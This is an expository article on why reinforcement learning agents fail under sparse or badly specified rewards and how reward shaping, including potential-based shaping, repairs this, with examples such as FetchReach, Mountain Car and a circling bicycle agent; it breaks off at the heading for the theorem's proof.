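# Why reinforcement learning can fail on a task's stated objective, and what reward shaping repairs

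## The stated objective, the training reward and the policy that is learned

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward is a number the agent receives after each action, computed by a rule that a human designer writes. Nobody has to show the agent the correct actions, so the method is attractive for walking, flying or playing a game, where people can recognise success much more easily than they can explain how to achieve it.

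The obvious choice is to reward the agent for exactly what the task requires, such as reaching a place or winning a race. Sometimes that works, but sometimes the agent learns nothing, settles on doing nothing, or collects the reward in a way its designer did not intend. Designers therefore often add rewards for signs of progress, a practice known as reward shaping, but these can also teach the agent the wrong behavior. Roy (2024) observes in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that not every researcher faces this difficulty, because most work reports results on established benchmarks with ready-made rewards. In a real application somebody has to write the reward, and Roy considers how they do it a major factor in whether the project succeeds.

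### A robot arm that has to touch a target

*Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes a simulated task called FetchReach, in which a robot arm with seven joints must bring its gripper to a given point in space. The agent chooses a small movement of the gripper 25 times a second. After each movement, it receives a reward of 0 if the gripper is within 5 centimetres of the target and −1 otherwise.

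The standard vocabulary for such a task comes from the theory of Markov decision processes. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, sets out this theory. The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next, which in this task means the angles and speeds of the joints and the position of the target. The *action* is the movement the agent chooses. The agent chooses according to a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each state. An *episode* is one attempt at the task, from a starting pose to the end.

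The agent's aim is to maximise the sum of the rewards still to come, not the next reward alone. This sum is the *return*, and from time step t onward it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R stands for the reward at each step and γ (gamma), the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The choice of γ matters a good deal. At γ = 0.9 the fiftieth reward, two seconds away for this arm, has less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first; at γ = 0.99 it still has about 61 per cent.

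Suppose an attempt lasts three steps, γ is 0.9, and the gripper arrives on the third. The rewards are −1, −1 and 0, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × (−1) + 0.81 × 0 = −1.9. If the gripper arrives on the second step and stays there, the return is −1. If it never arrives, the return is −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 = −2.71. The designer would rank the three attempts in the same order as their returns.

Both the arm's movements and the policy's choices may involve chance, so policies are judged by their average return. The *value function* V(s) is the expected return if the agent starts in state s and follows its policy. If the arm in some pose arrives on the second step half the time and misses the other half, the value of that pose is the average of −1 and −2.71, or about −1.86. The *action value* Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An *optimal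 policy* is one with the highest possible expected return.

### Learning from sampled returns

The agent starts without these values and has to estimate them. The simplest way is to try each action several times and average the returns. Suppose that from its starting pose the agent has moved forward in four attempts, with returns of −2.71, −1.9, −2.71 and −1.9, and has moved left in four others, with a return of −2.71 every time. Its estimate of Q is then about −2.31 for forward and −2.71 for left, so it makes forward more probable. It updates the policy in other states the same way, then collects new attempts with the improved policy. Practical systems have far too many states for a table of averages, so they estimate the values with a neural network or adjust the policy directly, but they still improve the policy by comparing returns.

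Now suppose that all eight attempts miss. Both averages are −2.71. One attempt may have brought the gripper to 6 centimetres from the target and another may have swung it behind the robot's back, but their returns are identical, so the agent has no basis for preferring either movement. A thousand more misses would make the estimate of that average more certain, but they would not provide the differences between returns that the agent needs to learn.

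An agent can learn from a constant *reward* if the return varies with its behavior. In what *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls the minimum-time specification, the agent receives −1 at every step and the episode ends when it reaches the goal. Without discounting, an arm that touches the target after 10 steps has a return of −10, and one that needs 40 has −40. The reward can also vary while the return stays the same. In an exercise by Sutton and Barto, a maze robot receives +1 for escaping and 0 at all other times, again without discounting, and does not get any better at escaping. If it always gets out eventually, every run has a return of 1, whether it took ten steps or ten thousand. A penalty for each step would fix this, and so would a discount factor below 1.

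The FetchReach reward is *sparse*, meaning that it distinguishes good behaviour from bad only when the agent succeeds, which is rare. How much this hurts learning depends on how often the agent succeeds by accident. If random movement brought the gripper to the target once in 10,000 attempts, the agent would need about 6,900 attempts for an even chance of a single success. At two seconds per attempt, that would take nearly four hours of continuous movement. The minimum-time reward has the same weakness, since an attempt that the designer cuts off after 50 steps has a return of −50 however close it came to succeeding.

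Even after the agent succeeds once, it must still work out which of its movements led to the success, a problem called *credit assignment*. *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* (Laud and DeJong, 2003) describes the feedback on an action as delayed and ambiguous. The rewards that follow one decision also follow the decisions around it, and a reward is weaker evidence about an action when more decisions separate the two. The number of possible movement sequences also grows quickly with their length. With six directions to choose from, there are 216 sequences of three movements and about 60 million of ten.

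Laud and DeJong summarize these difficulties in one quantity, the *reward horizon*, which is roughly the number of decisions an agent must make before it gets accurate feedback on the first of them. It can range from a single step to the whole task. They prove that the experience needed by a simple algorithm of their own grows exponentially with this horizon but does not depend on the total number of states. The proof does not cover the algorithms in common use, for which they offer a short experiment. Still, it gives a precise reason why a huge task with prompt feedback can be easier than a small one where all the feedback comes at the end.

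A *dense* reward shortens the wait by giving informative feedback at most steps. For the arm, the designer could penalise the agent after every movement by its distance from the target in metres. An attempt that passes through distances of 0.2, 0.15 and 0.1 then has a return of about −0.42, and one that drifts away through 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 has about −1.34. Both miss, but the agent can still learn from the returns which was better. According to *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025), practitioners use sparse rewards less often than dense ones for this reason, although sparse rewards are easier to understand and write. An agent trained on a dense reward can still miss the target, however. In *Predictive Coding for Boosting Deep Reinforcement Learning with Sparse Rewards* (2019), a simulated two-jointed arm trained with a penalty on distance and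 on the size of its actions occasionally overshot the goal and missed it.

### Where shaping comes from

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. The psychologist B. F. Skinner taught pigeons to peck a spot by giving food first for a slight turn towards it, then only for positions closer to it, and finally only when the beak touched it. A trainer who rewarded only the finished act might have waited forever, and *Shaping*, a set of lecture slides by Parr (2024), applies the same point to learning programs. Roboticists took up the idea in the early 1990s. In *Robot shaping*, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti (1994) used reinforcement learning to train simulated and real robots to perform predetermined behaviours. In the same year, Maja Matarić rewarded foraging robots for measurable progress as well as for achieving their goals. Wiewiora (2017), in *Reward Shaping*, defines the technique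 as adding supplemental rewards to a problem's natural reward to make it easier to learn. Skinner stopped rewarding slight turns once the bird had mastered them, but Laud and DeJong note that the shaping reward in a computer program is often fixed before training begins. An agent that has found an easy way to earn the reward for progress can then go on earning it indefinitely.

### What to achieve, and how

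Expressing a goal as a single number assumes what Sutton and Barto call the *reward hypothesis*, that everything people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of one numerical signal. Some researchers doubt that this is true of every goal. Even if it is, the hypothesis implies only that a suitable reward exists. The reward a designer has written may not express the goal, or an agent may be unable to learn from it.

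A small example from Muslimani and colleagues shows how a sensible-looking reward can go wrong. A car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. These rewards seem to be in the right order. But a policy that drives safely nine times in ten and crashes on the tenth has an expected return of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, which is better than staying parked. With these rewards, driving has the higher expected return whenever the crash rate is below one in six. Few owners would accept a crash rate anywhere near that high, and the designer could not have seen the problem by looking at each reward separately.

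Sutton and Barto advise that the reward should convey "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or holding the centre, because it might otherwise learn to take pieces and lose the game. Designers who know something about how to achieve the goal can put that knowledge elsewhere, such as in the agent's initial policy or value estimates. A reward can still have several parts. In the same chapter, Sutton and Barto suggest that a robot arm moving objects might earn +1 for each one it places and a small penalty for jerky motion. This follows their advice if the designer wants smooth movement for its own sake. If the designer is only guessing that smooth movement helps the arm place objects, the penalty is advice on method and carries the same risk as a reward for taking pieces.

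The advice is sound about what a reward should mean, but it works only if the agent can discover how to achieve the goal on its own. If a designer follows it strictly for the arm that never touches its target, the reward is correct but the robot never learns the task. Much of the later work on shaping looks for ways to give the agent hints without changing what counts as success. The best known is potential-based shaping, which adds reward when the agent makes progress and subtracts it when that progress is lost.

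### Where the learned policy and the designer's wishes part

People use "the goal" of the arm to mean four different things. The first is what the designer *wants*, which usually includes several things, such as touching the target quickly, leaving the glass beside it standing and not wearing out the arm's gears. The *stated objective* is the short version the designer would give if asked, "touch the target as soon as possible". The *training reward* is the number the agent receives. In FetchReach it already differs slightly from the objective, because a gripper that hovers 4 centimetres away scores the same as one that touches the target. The *learned policy* is what a particular algorithm arrives at after a finite number of attempts, and it need not be optimal even for the training reward. A theorem about optimal policies is therefore about the reward, and it may be of little use for predicting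 what a robot will do after a week of practice.

When a designer trains directly on the stated objective and the result disappoints, there are three common reasons, and they call for different repairs.

A correct objective may still give the agent too little signal to learn from. Suppose the arm receives a reward of +1 for touching the target, which ends the attempt, and −0.01 for every movement. Before its first success, an attempt with 50 movements earns −0.5 and holding still earns 0, so it learns to hold still. A policy that touched the target after 20 movements would earn 0.8, so the reward ranks the two policies correctly, but the agent has never tried the better one. More exploration, an easier starting position or a shaping reward could help.

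The objective may also leave out something the designer cares about. An arm that sweeps the glass off the table on its way to the target still earns the full reward, and more training will only make it sweep faster. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent earns a high reward through behaviour that defeats the designer's intention. A quick way to tell this case from the motionless arm is to compare the learned policy's return under the training reward with that of a policy the designer would be happy with. The learning has failed if the designer's preferred policy scores higher, whereas the reward is at fault if the learned policy does.

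Finally, the agent may be too limited to succeed using the stated objective alone, even when that objective is complete and success is achievable. For example, a barrier may stand between the arm and the target, so that the gripper must pull back and go around it, a detour of twenty movements. An agent that plans by simulating only five movements ahead will not discover that the detour leads to the target, even with a perfect model of the arm, and further practice does not let it plan further ahead. The designer does not value clearing the edge of the barrier for its own sake, but rewarding it may enable this agent to reach a target it would otherwise miss. Similarly, animals cannot sense the nutritional value of most of what they eat, but an appetite for certain tastes guides them to a workable diet.

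## Reaching a target when only success is rewarded

How long an agent takes to succeed by accident depends heavily on how much a mistake sets it back, as two small tasks show.

### A lock and a corridor

In a simple example, an agent must open a lock by making 20 correct presses in a row. Each press is a choice between two buttons, and a wrong one resets the lock. The agent receives a reward of 1 for opening the lock and 0 otherwise. If it presses at random and each attempt lasts 20 presses, it succeeds on average once in 2²⁰ attempts, or about once in a million. It would need roughly 727,000 attempts for an even chance of opening the lock at least once.

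Now suppose the agent starts against the wall at one end of a corridor, 20 steps from the other end. It moves one step at a time, left or right at random, and receives a reward of 1 for reaching the far end. As with the lock, the quickest solution is 20 correct choices, and the only reward comes after the last one. But here a wrong choice sets the agent back by at most one step.

To find how long this takes, let hₖ be the average number of moves the agent needs to get from position k to position k + 1. At the wall it can only move away, so h₀ = 1. Anywhere else, it advances half the time and otherwise drops back one position and has to return to k before trying again. So hₖ = 1 + ½(hₖ₋₁ + hₖ), which simplifies to hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + 2. The averages for positions 0 to 19 are therefore 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 39 moves, which add up to 20² = 400.

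If the agent can also press the lock's buttons without limit, opening the lock takes about 2.1 million presses on average, over 5,000 times as long as crossing the corridor. The rewards are equally sparse, so sparsity cannot explain the gap. Molinghen and Lenaerts (2025) show something similar in *Zero-Incentive Dynamics*, using a small grid with an exit. They disabled up to four moves that earned nothing, which raised the share of moves that earned a reward, but an agent moving at random then found the exit less often.

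Researchers use locks of this kind to test exploration. In DeepSea, a task in the *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019), the agent starts in the top left corner of an N × N grid and drops one row at each step while moving left or right. It finds the treasure only by moving right every time. The action that moves the agent right varies from cell to cell, so, as *Space-sampled Value Decay* (2026) notes, the agent cannot succeed by repeating one action. Bootstrapped DQN, an algorithm designed for efficient exploration, was the only one to score well in the original tests. *DARLING* (2026) uses a variant closer to the lock, in which a failed step sends the agent back to the start.

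Random pressing wastes most of the million attempts because it makes no use of what earlier attempts revealed. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (2017) considers an agent that moves right in DeepSea whenever it knows which action does so, and guesses otherwise. In a grid of N rows, this agent finds the treasure in (N + 1)/2 attempts on average, or about ten when N is 20. It has been told to go right, and a shaping reward can supply the same sort of hint.

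### Mountain Car and the appeal of standing still

The best-known task of this type is Mountain Car, which Andrew Moore introduced in his 1990 doctoral thesis. A car sits in a valley and has to reach a flag on the right-hand hill, but its engine is too weak to drive straight up. In the standard version, documented on Gymnasium's *Mountain Car* page, gravity on the steepest part of the slope pulls the car back two and a half times as hard as the engine pushes it. The car must build momentum by reversing up the opposite hill and rolling down, usually more than once.

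The reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the flag, and an attempt ends after 200 steps, so every failure has a return of −200. Random pushes tend to cancel out, and *Generative Adversarial Imagination for Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) puts the rate of accidental success below one in 5,000 actions. The task is therefore harder than the corridor but much easier than the lock.

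A second version lets the agent choose how hard to push, and its objective is to reach the flag with as little energy as possible. If aₜ is the force at step t, between −1 (full power left) and 1 (full power right), the reward given on Gymnasium's *Mountain Car Continuous* page is

rₜ = −0.1aₜ² + 100 if the car reaches the flag on that step, and −0.1aₜ² otherwise.

An attempt can last up to 999 steps. If the agent reaches the flag after 100 steps at full power, its return is 100 − 10 = 90. If it pushes with a random force throughout and fails, its return is about −33. With random pushes of half the strength, the return is about −8, and with no pushes it is 0. Failures in the lock carry no information, but here an agent that has not yet reached the flag learns from them to push less, like the arm in the previous section that learned to hold still. Pushing less makes the agent even less likely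 to reach the flag.

Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *GEP-PG*, measured how often this happens with DDPG, a popular algorithm for tasks where actions are continuous quantities such as force. DDPG trains one neural network, the critic, to estimate the value of actions, and another, the actor, to choose actions that the critic values highly. It explores through random noise. With noise added to the actions, the car reached the flag within 50,000 steps in only 22 per cent of 1,000 trials. Adding the noise to the actor's internal parameters instead raised this to 42 per cent.

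For comparison, Colas and colleagues ran a search that varied the policy at random, without using the reward. It reached the flag in fewer than 4,000 steps on average. Part of its advantage may be that a randomly chosen policy behaves consistently for a whole attempt, so its pushes can build momentum. Still, the task is evidently easy to solve by chance, and the agent trained on the reward did worse than this search.

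Xiao, Ramasubramanian and colleagues (2019), in *Potential-Based Advice for Stochastic Policy Learning*, used a different algorithm and a higher energy penalty of aₜ² per step. Without shaping, their agent learned to reach the flag in one run out of ten and settled at the bottom of the valley in the other nine. They then tried two shaping rewards. The first, for being further to the right and so nearer the flag, produced two successes in ten, which is hardly distinguishable from one. This is unsurprising, because the car has to move away from the flag to build up speed. The second, for pushing in the direction the car was already moving, worked better. It produced four successes in ten when they calculated it from the agent's next action and ten in ten when they used the previous action.

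An agent may fail to learn a task even if it eventually finds the reward. Matheron, Perrin and Sigaud (2019), in *The problem with DDPG*, built a task so simple that the agent succeeds by taking any step to the left from its starting point. They made one action in ten random, so that even a badly trained agent would regularly find the reward by chance. About 1 per cent of 10,000 runs still failed after 100,000 steps. The agent always learned the task when it found the reward in the first 50 steps, but only 87 per cent of the time when finding it took more than 1,600 steps.

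DDPG can get stuck because its actor adjusts its action in whichever direction the critic's estimate rises. Before any reward arrives, small errors in training can push the actor to an extreme, in this case always moving right at full speed. The critic then learns to assign value to stepping left and none to any step right. The estimate is flat around the actor's current action, so the actor has no slope to follow. Matheron and colleagues confirmed this by switching the data collection to perfect behaviour after 20,000 steps, which did not free the runs that were already stuck.

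### Reward horizon and effective horizon

These cases suggest measuring a task's difficulty by Laud and DeJong's reward horizon, roughly the wait for accurate feedback, rather than by how often the task gives a reward. More exactly, a task has a reward horizon of H if two conditions hold in every state that the best policy visits. First, the rewards of the next H steps alone must be enough to identify the best action, with a small chance of error. Second, the gap between the best plan and the alternatives must be large enough, compared with the random variation in their returns, to detect in a reasonable number of trials.

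Laud and DeJong tested how delaying a shaping reward affects learning in a simulated two-legged walker that takes about 30 actions per attempt. They used a reward that they knew worked well and delivered it after every action, or as an average after every five or fifteen. With feedback on every action, the walker first covered 11 metres after 1,400 attempts. It needed 2,700 attempts with feedback every five actions, 4,500 with feedback every fifteen and 7,000 with no shaping at all. Averaging blurs the signal as well as delaying it, so the delay may not account for the whole difference. But when Molinghen and Lenaerts delayed a reward for completing a subgoal by zero to four steps without averaging it, their agents also learned better policies with shorter delays.

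However, the reward horizon is 20 for both the lock and the corridor, because reaching a reward from the start takes at least 20 steps in each. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* (Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan, 2023) proposes a measure that accounts for what an agent can learn from acting at random, and defines it through a simple algorithm. To choose the first action of an episode, the algorithm tries every sequence of k opening actions m times, following each with random actions until the episode ends, and averages the returns for each sequence. It then fixes the first action of the sequence with the highest average return and repeats the procedure for each later action.

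With A actions to choose from and T steps per episode, this takes T²Aᵏm steps of experience. Since m can be written as a power of A, the total is also T²Aᴴ, where

H = k + log_A m.

The *effective horizon* is the smallest H that gives the algorithm at least an even chance of finding an optimal policy. If k is 1 for the lock, random presses after a correct first press open it once in 2¹⁹ attempts, so m must be on the order of 2¹⁹ and H is about 1 + 19 = 20. Looking further ahead does not help, because each extra step of planning doubles the number of sequences to try.

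Suppose the lock instead gives a reward at the end of the attempt, with one point for each correct press before the first mistake. The agent still waits 20 steps for any feedback, but an attempt now scores about 2 points on average if the first press is correct and nothing if it is wrong. A few attempts are enough to tell a correct first press from a wrong one, so the effective horizon is short. A long delay is therefore harmless if the returns from random behaviour still differ enough to distinguish good actions from bad ones.

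To test the measure, Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 tasks (67 Atari games, 55 levels from the procedurally generated Procgen games and 33 small MiniGrid grid worlds). They shortened some of the games to make this feasible and removed all chance from the tasks. In 104 of the tasks, an agent could behave optimally by choosing whichever action had the highest value assuming it would act at random from then on. PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, solved 80 of these 104 but only 15 of the other 51. The effective horizon also predicted how much experience PPO needed, with a rank correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.24 for a formula based on the full length of the task. For example, the effective horizon is at most 10.2 in the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway. PPO needed fewer than 1.5 million training steps there, whereas the worst-case formula implies about 10²⁵.

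*The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to tasks with randomness by giving each chosen action a 25% chance of being replaced by the previous one. The same one-step rule could still approximately solve more than half of the tasks.

The evidence on shaping is weaker. In the 2023 study of tasks without chance, Laidlaw and colleagues created 77 shaped versions of the MiniGrid tasks and compared the predicted change in training time with the actual change. They conclude that the effective horizon accurately captures the effect of shaping, but the correlations were only 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN, another standard algorithm. An older measure, which ignores all rewards beyond a fixed window, had a lower correlation for PPO (0.20) but a higher one for DQN (0.70). The results also imply that shaping typically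 changed training time by a factor of only about 1.3 for PPO and 1.9 for DQN. In these tasks, a designer could not count on a large gain from shaping, and the effective horizon would have been only a rough guide to where shaping might help. Calculating the effective horizon is also impractical for most real problems because it requires a complete map of the task.

### Three rewards for the same arm

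Shaping can also make the final policy worse. In *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, Vasan and colleagues trained a simulated two-jointed arm to bring its fingertip to a target on a flat surface, a task called Reacher. They wanted the arm to reach the target quickly and stay there, and they wrote three versions of the reward.

| Formulation | Reward at each step | End of the attempt | Average steps to target (easy version) |
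|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | Minus the distance to the target, or +1 inside it | After 1,000 steps | 56.9 |
| Contact | +1 inside the target, 0 elsewhere | After 1,000 steps | 49.6 |
| Minimum time | −1 | On reaching the target almost at rest | 18.5 |

The minimum-time formulation needs a rule for attempts that run out of time. In these cases, Vasan and colleagues moved the arm to a new starting pose, left the target where it was and kept counting steps, with an added penalty for the time a reset takes. An agent therefore cannot stop losing reward by waiting for the attempt to end. If the limit is 100 steps, the penalty is 20, and the arm runs out of time three times before reaching the target in 25 steps, the return is −3 × (100 + 20) − 25 = −385.

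Thirty agents were trained on each formulation with the same algorithm and settings, on an easy version with a large target and a hard one with a small target. Agents learned fastest with the distance reward. With the minimum-time reward, learning was slower and varied more from run to run. Yet when the 90 trained agents were tested, those trained on minimum time reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version and twice as fast on the hard one, and they stayed inside the target longer. Even when scored by the distance reward, they matched the distance-trained agents on the easy version and beat them on the hard one.

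The agents trained on the distance reward did worse than the minimum-time agents even when measured by that reward. One likely reason is that the distance and contact rewards give an agent little incentive to hurry. Over a 1,000-step attempt, an arm that arrives at step 50 instead of step 18 loses only about 3 per cent of the contact reward. With −1 per step, the same delay nearly triples the total penalty, though discounting during training would have narrowed this difference. Only the minimum-time agents had to come almost to a stop, which is useful practice for staying on the target, so that requirement may also explain some of their advantage.

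Vasan and colleagues repeated the comparison on two real robot arms that located the target by camera. The minimum-time policies again held the target longer and were again faster, but only marginally, so we should not expect a threefold improvement everywhere. The results more firmly support the conclusion that the robots could learn from the simple reward, and that the resulting policies were at least as good as those trained with a hand-designed guide.

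### How often an untrained agent succeeds

An agent can learn Reacher from success alone because an untrained arm hits the target fairly often. Vasan and colleagues let agents act at random for 20,000 steps, counted how often they reached the goal, and then trained them. More hits predicted better learning, both in Reacher and in a task where the agent swings a ball into a cup. They therefore adopted a working threshold of ten hits in 20,000 steps. At that rate, with their settings, about one in eight training batches would include a success.

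By this standard the corridor is easy, with about 50 successes in 20,000 random moves. Mountain Car falls short with fewer than four, and the lock would produce one success in about a hundred trials of that length. The threshold suits one algorithm with one set of parameters, so it is only a rule of thumb. But the test is quick, taking between 13 and 33 minutes on the four real robots that Vasan and colleagues used. All four passed it with a suitable time limit, then learned to reach their targets from camera images in two to three hours, with no reward except −1 per step.

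The time limit can change how often the agent succeeds by accident without changing the objective. If each attempt in the corridor lasts only 20 moves, the agent must move forward every time to succeed, which happens about once in half a million attempts. With 400 moves, it succeeds in about 63 per cent of attempts. For the lock, the same extension raises the chance only to about one in 5,500.

A longer time limit can reduce how often an agent reaches the target, since an agent that has wandered somewhere unhelpful may spend the rest of the attempt there. A robot arm searching for a bean bag on a table hit its target about 13 times in 20,000 steps with limits of 3 or 6 seconds, but fewer than 8 times with a limit of 30 seconds. Vasan and colleagues therefore recommend tuning the limit, like a learning rate. Designers often treat it as a fixed part of the task, and may add a shaping reward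 when a different limit would have been enough.

### Rewarding novelty and reusing failures

When accidental success is too rare, a designer can encourage exploration without saying where the goal is. A *novelty bonus* is an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. The simplest version counts visits to each state and gives a smaller bonus each time the agent returns. In the lock example, an agent that got five presses right for the first time would receive a bonus for reaching a new position, learn to return there, and try the sixth press. *Strategically Efficient Exploration in Competitive Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) notes that bonuses of this kind reliably solve DeepSea, the task that random exploration fails to solve.

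Counting helps little when almost every state is new, as with camera images. A common alternative trains a network to predict some feature of what the agent observes and gives the agent a bonus when the prediction is wrong, on the assumption that familiar things are predictable. This assumption fails for anything random. If a television in the room shows static, the predictions never improve and the bonus never fades, so the agent may earn more reward by watching the screen than by looking for the goal.

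Novelty bonuses can also compete with the objective. In DeepSea the treasure is at the edge of the unexplored region, so searching for new states also leads the agent toward the reward. *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration* (2021) introduced a corridor task in which the agent earns the most by reaching the goal and staying there. A novelty bonus pulls the agent away from the goal, so the designer has to balance the two rewards carefully. Unlike the potential-based shaping discussed in the next section, a novelty bonus is not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged.

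Another approach is to learn from failures. *Hindsight Experience Replay*, a method that Marcin Andrychowicz and colleagues published in 2017, applies to agents that receive the goal as part of their input. Suppose a robot arm aims for one point and ends up at another. The attempt failed, but it would have succeeded if the second point had been the target. The method stores a second copy of the attempt with that point as the goal and recalculates the rewards. The agent therefore gets examples of success from the beginning, and as it learns to reach more points, it becomes able to reach the ones the designer chose.

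This method needs no estimate of progress and rewards only reaching a goal, but it requires a task in which many different outcomes could serve as goals. It can be used for hitting a target but not for winning at chess, because a lost game cannot be relabelled as a win. Vasan and colleagues add that the method has had limited success with agents that work from images, and that an extension to such tasks placed restrictions on the camera and worked only for movement in a plane.

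## The bicycle that rode in circles, and potential-based shaping

In the Mountain Car experiments, a bonus for being nearer the flag helped little. A similar bonus did more harm on a simulated bicycle, where it led the agent to ride in circles. The theorem on potential-based shaping explains why, and it is probably the best-known result about reward shaping.

### Learning to ride

In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) required an agent to keep a simulated bicycle upright while riding it to a goal 1,000 metres away.

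*Hvordan lærer man en computer at køre på cykel?* (Danish for "How do you teach a computer to ride a bicycle?"; Randløv, 1998) describes the balancing problem. At each step the agent received five numbers: the bicycle's lean, the speed and acceleration of that lean, and the angle and turning speed of the handlebars. It then chose one of nine actions, each combining a push on the handlebars (left, right or none) with a shift of the rider's weight (left, right or none). The simulated front fork was vertical, which simplified the equations of motion but made the bicycle harder to ride.

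While learning to balance, the agent received a penalty when it fell and nothing otherwise. Any of several recent actions could have caused a fall, so the learning algorithm, Sarsa(λ), adjusts its value estimates for all of them. After each action, it moves its estimate of that action's value towards the reward it received plus the estimated value of the next action. It also keeps a *trace* of each recent action, and the trace fades exponentially. It adjusts the values of earlier actions in proportion to their traces. Randløv gives a typical half-life of about 35 steps. The value of an action taken 70 steps before a fall would then be adjusted a quarter as much as the value of the last action.

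In the first 151 attempts of one run, the longest ride covered 7 metres. On average, the agent fell about 500 times before it could stay upright for 1,000 seconds. The penalty was rare, but the agent could learn from its failures because discounting made a later penalty smaller. A ride that ended after 7 metres therefore had a better return than one that ended after 2.

Even after the agent learns to balance, it may wander for kilometres without coming near the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm therefore added a reward for riding towards the goal, with no penalty for riding away from it. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016) quotes their explanation that "such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

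Suppose the agent earns one point for every metre it gets closer to the goal and loses nothing for moving away. If it rides in a circle with a radius of 30 metres, it gets 60 metres closer during one half of each lap and 60 metres further away during the other, so each lap earns 60 points. A straight ride to the goal earns 1,000 points and then ends. Without discounting, the agent has earned more by circling after 17 laps, and it can go on circling.

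In the original account, the agent circled the starting point, although *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes it as circling the goal. On such a path it never came within 900 metres of the goal, so it could not learn the value of reaching it.

Randløv and Alstrøm then changed the reward to depend on the angle between the bicycle's heading and the direction of the goal, which penalized the agent for heading away. They also used two neural networks, one for balancing and one for steering. The agent learned to reach the goal, though not elegantly. Cook writes in *It Takes Two Neurons To Ride a Bicycle* that the reinforcement learning approach took 1,700 practice rides and that the agent still could not ride in a straight line. Cook's own controller, a network of two neurons, can ride towards a chosen goal, so a good policy for a bicycle can be very simple even when an agent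 needs a lot of practice to find one.

### The same fault in a chain of states

Klassen reproduces the fault in a much smaller problem. Four states, A, B, C and D, stand in a row with the goal to the right of D. The agent can step left or right. Every step gives a reward of −1, except the step from D to the goal, which gives 100. Without discounting, the best plan from A is to walk straight to the goal, for a return of −1 − 1 − 1 + 100 = 97.

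To encourage the agent, a designer adds a bonus of 3 for each step to the right between the four states. Those steps now earn −1 + 3 = 2, and the walk from A to the goal earns 106. But a step to the right followed by a step to the left earns 2 − 1 = 1 and leaves the agent where it started. The agent can always gain another point by making one more round trip before finishing, so going to the goal is never the best choice. Raising the reward at the goal to 1,000 would not help, because the agent can collect more than 1,000 points by stepping back and forth.

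Discounting limits how much an agent can gain by collecting the bonus repeatedly. At γ = 0.99, an agent in D can earn 100 by stepping to the goal, while stepping back and forth forever is worth about 49. Stepping back and forth becomes the better option when γ exceeds about 0.995. Whether a faulty bonus changes the optimal policy can therefore depend on a discount factor that the designer chose for some other reason.

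Penalizing the agent for losing progress, as well as rewarding it for making progress, fixes this. The designer gives each state a *potential*, written Φ, which estimates how close it is to success. Here Φ is 0 for A, 3 for B, 6 for C, and 9 for both D and the goal. On each step, the agent receives the potential of the state it enters minus that of the state it leaves.

| Reward | Step right | Step left | Both steps |
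|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| Bonus for moving right | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| Difference in potential | +2 | −4 | −2 |

With the potentials, the pair of steps earns −2, as it did without shaping. The agent still receives 2 for each step in the right direction.

The differences in potential along any path add up to the potential at the end minus the potential at the start, just as a walker who returns to the same spot on a hillside has climbed as far as they have descended, whatever route they took. The walk from A to the goal therefore gains 9 from shaping whether or not the agent turns back on the way. For the bicycle, a potential equal to minus the distance to the goal would add 60 points on one half of a 30-metre circle and subtract 60 on the other.

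When the agent discounts later rewards, the shaping reward needs the same discount factor:

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current state, a the action and s′ the next state. To see why, add up the discounted shaping rewards from the first few steps. The first step contributes γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀), the second γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁), and the third γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂). Each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After T steps only γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀) is left, and how to treat the first of these terms when an attempt ends is a matter for the next section.

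Parr notes that practitioners sometimes leave out the γ. At γ = 0.99, a trip from A to B and back would then earn a shaping reward of 3 − 0.99 × 3 = 0.03. That is harmless in the chain, where the two steps carry a total penalty of about 2, but it could matter in a task where moving has no penalty.

### The soccer robot

Parr gives another example of a bonus that an agent can collect repeatedly. A soccer robot should score goals, but goals are rare, so its designer adds a reward for touching the ball. The robot learns to vibrate beside the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score.

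Parr also describes a bicycle agent that receives extra reward for staying upright, a different shaping reward from the one Randløv and Alstrøm used. If turning towards the goal risks a fall, the agent may get the most reward by continuing to ride in circles. A designer could try to fix both cases by making the bonus small compared with the reward for the real goal, but Parr calls this tricky in practice. A bonus small enough to be safe over a short attempt may be too large over a long one.

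A potential removes the need to get this balance right. The designer could give the soccer robot a higher potential when it has the ball than when it doesn't. The robot would gain reward by winning the ball and lose reward by letting it go, so repeating the two would bring no net gain. Holding on to the ball would bring no further bonus, and with discounting it would bring a small penalty at each step.

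### The theorem and its proof

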